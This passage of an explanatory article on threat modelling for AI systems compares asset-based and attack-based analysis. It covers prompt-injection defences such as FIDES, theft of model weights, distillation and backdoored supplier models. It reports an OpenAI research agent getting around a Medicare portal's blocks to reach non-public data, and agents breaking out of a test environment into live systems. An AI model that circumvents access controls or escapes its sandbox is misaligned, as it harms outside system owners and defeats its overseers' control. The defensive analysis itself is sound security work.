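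Attackers don't necessarily invent techniques at that rate. Cunningham and Dotter credit more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques to a single project between MITRE and 16 companies, and people may already have known about some of those attacks. Catalogues also change for reasons that have little to do with new attacks. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion" tactic into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". A team that had sorted its findings under the old name would have to re-sort them before comparing them with newer ones.

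Attackers also respond to defences. NIST calls this threat shifting and lists four things an attacker might change. For a seller trying to get a banned advertisement past the filter, they could be:

- Time: the seller waits and studies the filter for longer.
- Target: the seller moves to a platform with weaker screening.
- Resources: the seller buys more accounts after the platform limits uploads.
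- Method: the seller gives up on blurred text and tries to plant a backdoor.

The main problem for an attack-based team is an attacker who changes method, because the new method may not be on the team's list. This affects an asset-based team less if both methods need the same capability. For example, blurring a word and replacing it with one that sounds alike both need control over the uploaded image, which is already in the footprint. But the footprint can become wrong if the attacker's resources change. If the seller bribes a reviewer, an outsider gains an employee's access.

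Defences tuned to known prompt attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt to them, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

A team can instead assume that some text will fool the model, and limit what the model can do afterwards. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, take this approach. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, developed at Microsoft.

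In an assistant like the firm's, the model can only request the use of the email tool, and ordinary software carries out the request. FIDES adds a check to that software, so the decision to allow an action doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

The check uses labels. Every piece of data has one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists who may read it. If the model produces z from x and y, then:

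z is trusted ⇔ x and y are both trusted

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are allowed to read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev are allowed to read an email. A summary of both may then go only to Ben and Carla.

Before each action, the software applies one or both of two policies. Under the integrity policy, an action with real consequences, such as a payment, can go ahead only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data. The team can require the same of particular details, such as the recipient. Under the confidentiality policy, the assistant may send data d to recipients R only if they may all read it:

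R ⊆ readers(d)

The confidentiality policy alone doesn't stop prompt injection. A malicious email could still make the assistant send a message, but only to people already allowed to read the information in that message.

Applied to an ordinary assistant, these rules would block a lot of legitimate work. As soon as a stranger's email entered the prompt, everything the model decided afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. If an employee asks for a summary of the latest three emails to go to a colleague, it works like this:

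1. The planning model asks for the emails. The software stores the untrusted text and shows the model only a name for it, such as "emails_0".
2. The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise whatever is stored under that name.
3. The software stores the summary under another name and labels it untrusted.
4. The planning model asks the email tool to send the stored summary to the colleague, without having read it.

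An instruction hidden in one of the emails can't change the recipient, because the planning model never sees it.

In other tasks, the planning model has to learn something from the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The second model can then be limited to answering yes or no. A team may decide to let the system act on that answer, since an attacker can influence only one bit. The planning model can also open the full text, but its later decisions then count as untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) names this as a difference from CaMeL, where the plan can't depend on what the tools return.

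### What the limits guarantee and what they cost

If the labels and policies are right, the software never carries out an action that breaks a policy, whatever the injected text says. The check doesn't look at the wording, so it also covers wordings nobody has thought of yet.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with 36 attacker goals. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic assistant and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either. The security therefore comes from the checks, and hiding the text helps the assistant stay useful when they are on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

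| Assistant | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy causes many tasks to fail, especially in banking and messaging. In over 40% of those tasks, the assistant has to read data before it can decide what to do, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Many of the banking failures were intentional. For example, a user might ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

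Some of the drop in task completion came from the model's mistakes in handling the stored text. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a stronger reasoning model, completion of the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so the drop would probably be smaller with current ones.

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, object to the comparison because real assistants often ask a person to approve consequential actions, while the basic assistant in these tests acts without asking. They therefore counted the tasks that each assistant could finish without any approval. With the model o3-mini, an assistant that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%, and FIDES finished 50.1%. A new version that tells the planning model about the policies finished 59.1%. It can also ask the user to vouch for an email once, instead of asking about each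 of ten actions that the email calls for. By this measure, the labels make the assistant more useful, but only for a firm that would otherwise insist on approvals.

### What stays exposed

An email can still corrupt the content of an answer. In the summary example, it could make the second model return an empty summary, which the assistant would send to the right person. FIDES also treats the user, the firm's instructions and the tool descriptions as trusted, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who writes a tool's description. Someone who can see which tools the assistant uses may learn a little about the data behind its choices. The labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but the email may have been shared more widely.

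*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, gives less encouraging results for this kind of defence. It tests a control modelled on CaMeL and another called Progent, which allows a tool call only if a policy permits it. In nine of ten comparisons, the controls produced no statistically significant reduction in successful attacks. Progent also reduced the assistant's usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. The researchers adapted both controls to agents that work through a command shell and limit their conclusion to those versions. A shell may be a particularly hard case, because a single tool can read, change or send almost anything. A team should therefore test its own version rather than rely on a guarantee proved for another.

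### Why such limits follow from an asset list

To set these limits, the firm must decide which sources it trusts, who may read each document and which actions have consequences. An asset-based analysis produces most of this information. The footprint already records that an outsider can contribute to the prompt, and that the prompt influences the assistant's actions. The labels can break the link between the prompt and those actions while still allowing strangers to send messages to the mailbox.

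The firm still has to know that a model may obey instructions in the text it reads, but it doesn't have to know which instructions work. An attack-based team could reach the same design by assuming that the step "get the model to follow the instructions" always succeeds, and blocking the steps after it. But if the team treats each published prompt as a separate problem, it will probably end up with a filter for known prompts.

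### Asset lists age too

The firm's asset list also becomes outdated when the assistant changes. Suppose the firm lets the assistant keep notes between conversations. The assistant saves a line from a stranger's email and later reads it back as part of its own memory. If the software didn't save the "untrusted" label with the note, the stranger's text now counts as trusted. A new tool causes a similar problem if nobody decides which policy applies to it. NIST warns that any risk assessment is useful only for a limited time, because an organisation's work, its systems and the threats it faces all change.

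The firm has more control over this kind of ageing. It can refuse to connect a new tool until somebody has updated the footprint, but it can't stop people from publishing attacks. Its control only covers changes that go through the firm. An employee might connect a private calendar, or the supplier might add a feature without the firm noticing.

### An attack that nobody outside can describe

OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced in December 2026 that each had found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography now used to secure internet traffic. The flaws don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods.

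MITRE can't write a useful entry for an attack whose method and target are secret. A team couldn't tell from a general entry on breaking encryption whether its own system is exposed. By contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a signature scheme called HAWK and on a reduced version of the AES cipher, so anybody can add them to a catalogue, even though neither affects systems in use.

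A team can still act on the December statement if it knows where its system relies on the older methods. For the firm's assistant, these places might include the connection to the supplier, employees' logins and the signatures on software updates. The firm can then move each to the new standards without knowing how the attack works. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and critical systems earlier. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), US security agencies have also urged government and private companies to upgrade quickly.

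The asset list also helps decide what to change first. Somebody could record the traffic to the supplier today and decrypt it years later, so a connection that carries confidential documents should be among the first to change. Logins can change later, because a login only has to withstand attack while it is in use.

A team that had listed only Intel's eight asset types wouldn't have this inventory, since none of them covers encryption. It would need Intel's wider definition of an asset, which includes anything that protects another asset. Even with the inventory, the team would have needed news of an attack, though not the details, to know it should hurry.

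### Harm without an attacker

In one of the banking tests of FIDES, an assistant did something risky although nobody was attacking it. The user had asked it to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software had hidden the transactions' subject lines because they were untrusted. The model saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without looking at the subject line. This broke no policy, because the amounts and dates counted as trusted. An attack catalogue has no entry for this kind of guess by a model, but a team that starts from the password would ask what can change it, and might require the user's approval for every change.

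A more serious case involved an OpenAI agent and the Australian government's portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, OpenAI asked the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal refused some of the agent's requests and that the agent found a way around the blocks. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that weren't public, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that it also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and said its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

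The portal's owner could reasonably have used an attack-based analysis to find the weakness. Getting around an access control is the same technique whether a criminal or a misbehaving research agent does it, and ATT&CK covers attacks on public websites. The analysis might also have led the owner to check whether a break-in would show up in its logs. The government's systems didn't detect this one. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and notified the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

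OpenAI's position was different because the agent was its own. A team considering attacks on the agent would look for somebody who might deceive it, but there is no report that anybody did. The team could still have found a useful protection by accident. If it had asked whether a malicious web page could make the agent attack another website, it might have restricted the sites the agent could contact.

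An asset-based team can give the agent its own footprint, as the firm did for the contractor and the client, by asking what the agent itself could read, change or withhold. It doesn't have to assume that anyone is attacking. For an agent with open access to the web, the footprint would include sending requests to any public site. The team would have to act on the footprint directly, because matching it against a list of attacks on AI might produce nothing. It would also have to look beyond OpenAI's property, since the portal belonged to somebody else.

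Labels like those in FIDES might not have prevented the breach, because the task came from a trusted user, the agent wasn't leaking secrets, and a team might well class web requests as harmless. A list of permitted sites would have been a more direct limit, though such limits can also fail. ITPro reports that OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had broken out of an isolated test environment and into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The asset list should therefore include the barrier around an agent, and the threat model should count the agent among those who might get past it.

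The team also needs a different way to estimate likelihood when there is no attacker. NIST assesses attackers by their intent, capability and choice of target, but suggests using historical evidence and other data for events without one. An agent that goes beyond its task has capability, but asking what it intends may not help much, so past incidents are probably the better guide. There are now several to learn from. Jose and Thomas report that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems.

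## What if an asset is hard to name, or belongs to someone else?

An asset-based analysis covers only the assets the team lists. A file of weights is easy to list because it has a name and a location, unlike the trust that staff place in an assistant's answers. A model bought from a supplier is also easy to name, but the team can't see how the supplier made it.

### Safety and trust as assets

Some published lists go well beyond files. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, which advises teams to start with assets instead of attacks, gives five examples:

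- users' safety, especially when they may act on the system's guidance
- users' trust in what the system produces and does
- the privacy and security of sensitive data
- the integrity of instructions, prompts and contextual data
- the integrity of an agent's actions and their effects further on

Microsoft's companion page, *Complete AI threat modeling*, adds the correctness of answers as an asset. Microsoft argues that teams often under-protect trust and correctness even though failures there do the most lasting damage, but it offers no data for either claim.

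An agent's actions fit the Intel vocabulary well because Intel already counts tool actions as outputs, and the firm with the email assistant has recorded that an outsider can influence those. Trust is harder to describe in it, because nobody can download or overwrite trust. Of the nine capabilities, only "influence" clearly applies. Everybody who can affect an answer has that capability, including the outsider, the employee and the model's supplier, so the entry would be the same for every attacker and wouldn't help the team choose a defence.

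Intel's capabilities describe access to something inside the system, while trust exists in people's minds and depends on what the system tells them. The team can follow that dependency backwards until it reaches something an attacker could touch. To do this, it has to name an event that it wants to prevent. For the assistant, the results might be:

| Microsoft's asset | Event to prevent | What an attacker would have to reach | Capability |
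|---|---|---|---|
| Users' safety | The assistant gives a warehouse worker the wrong instructions for a chemical spill | The safety manual in the document store | Make limited changes |
| Users' trust | The assistant repeats a stranger's false claim as fact | The prompt | Contribute |
| Sensitive data | A confidential contract leaves the firm | The outputs | Partially inspect |
| Integrity of instructions | Text in an email overrides the firm's instructions | The prompt | Contribute |
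| Integrity of actions | The assistant sends a message that nobody wanted | The outputs | Influence |

Shostack objected that assets such as reputation are too remote from any threat a team could mitigate. "Users' trust" on its own has the same problem, which the named events solve. Asking what the system should never do, as Microsoft suggests, is a good way to find those events. The firm might answer that the assistant must never send a contract to anyone outside the deal, and ordinary software can enforce that rule.

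The vocabulary stops helping when people trust the assistant too much. Microsoft's guidance also covers overreliance, in which users accept wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot. No attacker has changed anything and the users' trust is intact, but the firm needs that trust to match how reliable the assistant is. It could test this by mixing 50 answers it knows are wrong into a trial and counting how many the staff catch. If they catch only five, the firm should probably change how the assistant displays its sources, whatever the footprint shows about attackers.

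### One asset and 38 ways to steal it

Model theft gives an asset-based analysis a much clearer starting point. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, starts with the weights of the most capable models and lists 38 ways to steal them. These fall into nine categories and range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, planted job candidates and military takeover. RAND's analysts interviewed 32 experts and included a route if they found evidence of its real-world use, if most experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts testified to secret cases.

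Choosing what to protect is the asset-based part of this work. The attack routes came from the literature and from experts' knowledge of past attacks, so identifying them is the attack-based part.

RAND chose the weights partly because they are valuable and partly because a company can realistically protect them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The weights are also easier to protect than the architecture, because a file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed, while an engineer can memorise the architecture. A list of assets may therefore reflect what a company can defend as well as what it values.

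RAND then defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider with fewer resources but more access | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
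| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The experts helped score each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 for each class of attacker. Let s(v, k) be the score of route v for attackers of class k. A measure that blocks v then belongs at

level = min{k : s(v, k) > 1}

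The measure first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the route. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for state agencies, so a company that aims for level 3 can leave them open. RAND adjusted the levels after further consultation, because measures interact and a company needs backups in case one fails. The scores are rough averages of expert opinions that sometimes differed widely. For example, the experts' views on working out the weights from a model's answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

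A single entry for "the weights" can still mislead a team, because there may be several copies. The team needs an entry for each one, including any kept by accident. RAND treats less secure copies as a separate attack route, and mentions leftover training checkpoints and temporary copies that a researcher forgot to delete. Its examples from outside AI include the theft of a government employee's laptop, which held personal data on 17.5 million American veterans and serving personnel.

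### Know-how that fits into a conversation

RAND's follow-up took on an asset that isn't a file at all. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, examined the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. The computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Over a year, this is a gain of

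2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

so a company with a year's lead in know-how could match a rival's model with roughly a third of the computing power. A thief would benefit only with enough computing power, data and engineers to use the idea, but could apply it to every later model.

The same insight may exist in code, in an internal document and in several people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore don't match protective measures to types of insight. They identify 44 routes in the same nine categories, six of them specific to insights. These six include former employees, people who draw secrets out in conversation, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts they consulted thought even amateurs could use some routes, including exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

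Their main remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that fewer people and devices hold a whole idea. This becomes expensive at the higher levels, where a company might need isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

In the Intel scheme, the term "inspect" describes overhearing an important idea well enough, but it is harder to decide where to list the idea as an asset. "Hyperparameters" covers architecture and training settings, but not a researcher's knowledge of why they work. A team that examines its system stage by stage could easily miss the risk that its researchers will be overheard at the pub where they meet.

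### Copying a model through its answers

Somebody who wants a model's abilities may not need its weights or its makers' know-how. In distillation, developers collect answers from a strong model and train another model to produce similar ones. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, but it can transfer selected skills to a smaller model that costs less to run.

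An inventory that lists only the weights misses distillation, since the weights file never moves. A team that starts from the weights can still identify distillation if it also knows the attacks, and RAND's list of routes includes it. But RAND leaves the misuse of legitimate interfaces out of scope, and distillation can look much like ordinary use to the provider.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged, for example, that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and that StepFun had targeted reasoning and coding. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports the agencies' claim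 that the companies used a grey market of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and terms of use.

China's foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and called on the US to stop making false accusations, Rozen and Vicens (2026) report in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*. At talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, a US official told Reuters. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

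It isn't clear how much the copying achieved. The same US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several.

### Which copying counts as an attack?

A provider could add "the model's abilities" to its list of assets, but it would then have to decide who is attacking them. In the Intel analysis, copying a model requires only choosing inputs and seeing the answers, which every paying customer can do. The provider can therefore tell from the footprint that distillation is possible, but can't use it to tell a distiller from an ordinary customer.

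The law doesn't settle the question either. Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?* reports that developers widely accept distilling their own models and models whose weights are public. Some legal specialists doubt that distilling a closed model is theft, because a model's output is unlikely to count as intellectual property in the way a book does. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors, so a distiller may be breaching a contract. Chinese developers also seem unsure, as one person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the developers had asked their regulator where ordinary use ends and organised collection begins.

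A provider can write its own rule, but each obvious test has a gap:

| Test | Copying it would cover | Copying it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the customer building a rival model? | A competitor that buys answers openly | Any project whose purpose the provider can't see |
| Is the customer hiding who or where they are? | Networks of fake accounts | A competitor that uses its own name |
| Does the account send unusually many queries? | One account that collects everything | A collection spread over many accounts |

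Anthropic's figures show the problem with counting queries. It alleged that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is an average of

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 667 exchanges per account

A busy programmer could easily reach that number in a few weeks. The provider would have to notice that the accounts belong together, for instance from shared payment details or similar questions.

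The purpose test also depends on what the provider fears. A seller who copies the advertisement filter to practise disguising advertisements isn't building a rival filter, so terms that ban only competing models wouldn't cover the copying. The platform would do better to forbid any training on its verdicts.

Listing specific abilities as assets helps more than listing "abilities" in general. The agencies accused MiniMax of extracting chain-of-thought data, the step-by-step text a model produces while working on a problem. Intel puts this text under output details, separate from the answer. A provider that lists it as an asset can decide to show customers only a summary, which makes each answer less useful for training, though honest customers would also lose some of the explanation.

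### Trusting a supplier's model

For the customer, the same model is a consumed asset, meaning one that a team uses but did not make and cannot fully inspect. The team can't complete a purely attack-based analysis of the model, because it can't check the steps of a poisoning attack inside the supplier's training system. In the Intel method, the team instead records what an attacker could have done to the model before it arrived, and why it rules out anything worse.

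Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues offer three kinds of reason for assuming a capability. They call this quantifying the assumptions, but it gives the team a justification for each capability rather than a number. The team still has to judge how strong each reason is.

| Reason | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance: records follow the model from creation to deployment | The firm received the model that the supplier made | The supplier may have trained it on poisoned text without knowing |
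| Reputation: the producer is a large AI company, not an anonymous account | The producer probably protects its systems better | Well-protected companies also suffer breaches |
| Scrutiny: many people use and study the model | Somebody has probably noticed common faults | Rare triggers, and changes to one particular copy |

Provenance is the strongest of the three against a swapped file, but it is weak against backdoors planted through public text. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 documents, and a supplier could keep perfect records of a web crawl that contained such documents.

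The supplier's reputation is weaker evidence. RAND names Google, Microsoft and US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token that granted broader permissions than intended. The team also can't tell from a good reputation which capability to rule out, because the supplier may guard its weights closely and still train on text that anyone can contribute to.

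Scrutiny works well for faults that ordinary users would run into, but an attacker chooses a backdoor trigger that those users won't enter. Suppose the trigger is three random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10¹⁵ possible triggers, so testing a billion different ones would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Testers may have better methods than guessing, but the number of satisfied users is poor evidence that no backdoor exists. The Pillar Security and Fujitsu researchers who altered prompt templates left the weights unchanged, so even a thorough study of the weights would have missed that attack.

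The reasons are more useful when the team ties each one to a particular capability. The team can check the claim "No outsider could change the weights after training, because the supplier signs each release and we verify the signature", but not "We trust the supplier". Because the first claim covers only changes after training, readers can also see that outsiders might have contributed to the training data. The team should also note what would overturn the assumption, such as news of a breach or a new version of the model.

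Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest that suppliers describe their security guarantees in the same terms, without opening their systems. For example, the firm's supplier could state that nobody outside the company can contribute to its fine-tuning data. The firm would still have to trust the supplier, but it could include the statement in the footprint and hold the supplier to it in a contract.

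The firm also depends on others for access to the model. In July 2026, the US Treasury secretary suggested that the US might blacklist Chinese AI companies over distillation. According to Hindustan Times, a blacklist might block users in the US and elsewhere from accessing Chinese models. A government or supplier can therefore "withhold" a consumed model without attacking anything. A firm that holds its own copy of the weights is probably less exposed than one that calls a hosted service, though it could still lose updates and support.

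### Component lists

A team can't do any of this for a model it doesn't know it is using. An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI system, such as its models, datasets and software libraries, with details such as version and supplier. For the firm's assistant, it should include the supplier's language model, any separate model that searches the documents, the prompt template, and the libraries that connect them.

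How much such a list can reveal depends on its level of detail. In one of RAND's cases, somebody got a malicious package into a prerelease version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, in place of a component called torchtriton. The package then extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. A list with only the component's name would have looked the same before and after the swap. A list that also recorded the file's source and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, could have exposed the swap if somebody had compared the new hash with a trusted one. A hash first recorded after the swap would only have identified the malicious file.

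For a hosted model, the firm has no file to fingerprint. It sees a name and perhaps a version number, and the supplier could change the model without changing either. The firm can instead run a fixed set of test questions regularly, which may reveal a change in behaviour but not its cause.

Even a complete component list would not be a complete asset list. It records what is in the system but not who can change each part, so the team has to add those capabilities itself. It also leaves out things the system uses but doesn't contain, such as a cloud computing quota. An intruder who used up the firm's quota would stop the assistant from working. Google's threat-intelligence group reported in September 2026 that hackers increasingly target AI assets, and CNN quotes the group as including these quotas among them.

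## How does each approach decide what matters most?

To rank threats, a team needs to know how much harm each would do and how likely it is. A list of assets helps the team estimate harm, because the owner of a customer database, for example, can say roughly what a leak would cost. A list of attacks helps it estimate likelihood, because the list describes what an attacker has to do and sometimes whether anybody has done it.

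In NIST's guidance on business impact analysis, an organisation's leaders determine which assets its mission depends on, and system owners then derive impact values from those decisions. Threat analysis for cars has the same division. Bühl writes in *Asset Identification and Impact Rating* that the asset step determines the impact part of the risk and the feasibility of attacks determines the rest. In the example matrix he cites, a threat with negligible impact gets the same risk value however easy the attack is.

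A list of attacks can be a poor guide to their impact. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) reports the criticism that MITRE ATLAS doesn't weight its attacks by impact. A list of assets, meanwhile, doesn't show how often anybody tries to steal them.

### The law firm's estimates

The law firm that tried ThreatFinderAI, the asset-centric tool described earlier, went on to put money on its residual risks. The step that removes personal details from prompts might fail, which could bring a fine and drive customers away. A letter might also include copyrighted text from the case files, which come from a commercial service, and lead to a legal dispute. The estimates in von der Assen and colleagues' paper are in Swiss francs (CHF):

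| Consequence | Events in ten years | Loss per event | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0 to 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 90% |
| Customer losses | 0 to 5 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 90% |
| Legal dispute | 0 to 1 | 200,000 to 300,000 | 95% |

The tool turned each range into a probability distribution. For the size of a loss it used a log-normal distribution, in which most losses are moderate and a few are very large. For the number of events N it used a Poisson distribution, which suits events that happen independently at a steady average rate λ:

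P(N = n) = e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!

It then drew values from both distributions 100,000 times to simulate the total loss. The "optimistic", "expected" and "pessimistic" figures are the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the simulated totals. The table compares these results with two simple checks on the original ranges.

| Consequence | Midpoints multiplied | Maximums multiplied | Optimistic | Expected | Pessimistic |
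|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 55,000 | 200,000 | 69,162 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Customer losses | 750,000 | 2,500,000 | 1,177,150 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute | 125,000 | 300,000 | 0 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

### Do the results fit the estimates?

The midpoints for customer losses are 2.5 events and CHF 300,000 per event, which gives CHF 750,000 over ten years. The tool's expected figure is more than twice that. All three pessimistic figures are also higher than the maximum number of events times the maximum loss.

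That alone doesn't prove a mistake, because the ranges for customer losses carry only 90% confidence and some simulated totals should fall outside them. But a total above CHF 2.5 million requires either more than five events or an average loss above 500,000. The number of events can't be less than zero, so all the remaining 10% might lie above five. If the remaining 10% for the loss is split evenly between both ends of its range, the average loss will exceed 500,000 at most 5% of the time. Together, these allow about 15% of the totals to exceed 2.5 million, but in the published results 20% exceed 2.67 million.

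A more conventional fit gives a much lower figure. A Poisson distribution with λ ≈ 3.15 produces five events or fewer 90% of the time. A log-normal distribution with 90% of its losses between 100,000 and 500,000 has a mean of about 252,000. The average total is then

3.15 × 252,000 ≈ 794,000

This is close to the midpoint estimate and less than half the published figure. The paper doesn't give the fitted parameters, so readers can't tell whether the tool fitted the ranges unusually or made an error. But the amounts don't follow from the ranges as they are usually read, and are not a sound basis for setting a budget.

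The period the results cover is also unclear. The paper calls them annualised, but the estimates cover ten years. If the results also cover ten years, customer losses would cost about CHF 182,000 a year. If they are annual, the cost would be CHF 1.8 million a year. A firm that expected the model to save it CHF 500,000 a year might adopt it under the ten-year reading but reject it under the annual one.

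The ranking is more reliable than the amounts. Customer losses come first, the legal dispute second and the fine third, whether the firm uses the midpoints or the simulation. Customer losses make up about 81% of the sum in both cases. If the firm only wants to know which problem to work on first, the answer is customer losses, though both rankings rest on the same guesses.

The guesses about loss are easier to defend than the range of zero to five events, because the participants could consult Swiss privacy law about fines and a firm knows roughly what a customer is worth. The range of events has no comparable basis, and von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove such estimates correct with so little data on AI risks.

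### Likelihood from published experiments

One way to get better numbers is to take them from research on attacks. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, do this automatically. Their method starts from a list of attacks, each with the conditions it needs, such as the ability to alter training data. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about one kind of attacker, perhaps a customer or an employee, and each condition f receives a score from 0 to 1. The method multiplies the scores:

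feasibility = ∏ score(f)

It rescales the result, then multiplies it by the attack's success rate in published experiments on similar systems and by an impact score. The impact score is based on the owner's answers about how bad wrong outputs, leaks or wasted computing resources would be, and it is the asset-based part of an otherwise attack-based method.

An experiment covers only half of likelihood as NIST defines it. It can measure how often an attack works, but not how often anybody tries it, because the researchers initiate every attack themselves. Some invented numbers for the advertisement filter show how much this can matter:

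| | Blurred text | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Success rate in experiments | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Feasibility × success rate | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Attempts per year | 50,000 | 0.1 |
| Successes per year | 20,000 | 0.045 |

If the backdoor and blurred text had equal impact, the team would rank the backdoor slightly higher based on the published experiments. But blurred text is by far the more common problem once the team counts attempts.

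The experiments also reflect what researchers like to study. In Shapira and colleagues' collection, 56% of the publications concern computer vision, and only 4% of the recorded attacks target availability. That 4% is not evidence that attackers rarely try to take systems down.

### Do attackers use the attacks that researchers study?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for attacks attempted in practice. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would alter the model's output, and many published attacks use it to find the most damaging change. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved such an attack. They then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the model's output was uncertain for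 about 9,000 samples. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found low-effort tricks that phishers have used for decades.

The sample contains only pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it would exclude any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

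A real attacker will choose the method that works for the least money and effort. Researchers usually measure effort by the number of queries an attack sends to the model, which leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. An attacker who needs a phishing page today may well prefer the third-place team's approach. In a review of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, only three gave a cost in dollars.

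Grosse and colleagues' survey of 271 practitioners, conducted between April and July 2023, approached the question from the defenders' side. The share of systems open to outsiders differed widely between attacks:

| Attack | Share of respondents whose systems gave outsiders the access it needs |
|---|---|
| Backdoor planted through the training data | 4.7% |
| Evasion with access to the model itself | 4.1% |
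| Evasion without access to the model | 34.6% |
| Copying the model through queries | 35.3% |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | 37.3% |

The shares for the last three attacks are upper limits, because many systems restrict queries. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries and another 16% allowed any number, while most research on copying models assumed between 100 and 100,000. The figure for backdoors is probably too low, because it leaves out data gathered from public sources and almost half the respondents fine-tuned a model that somebody else had made.

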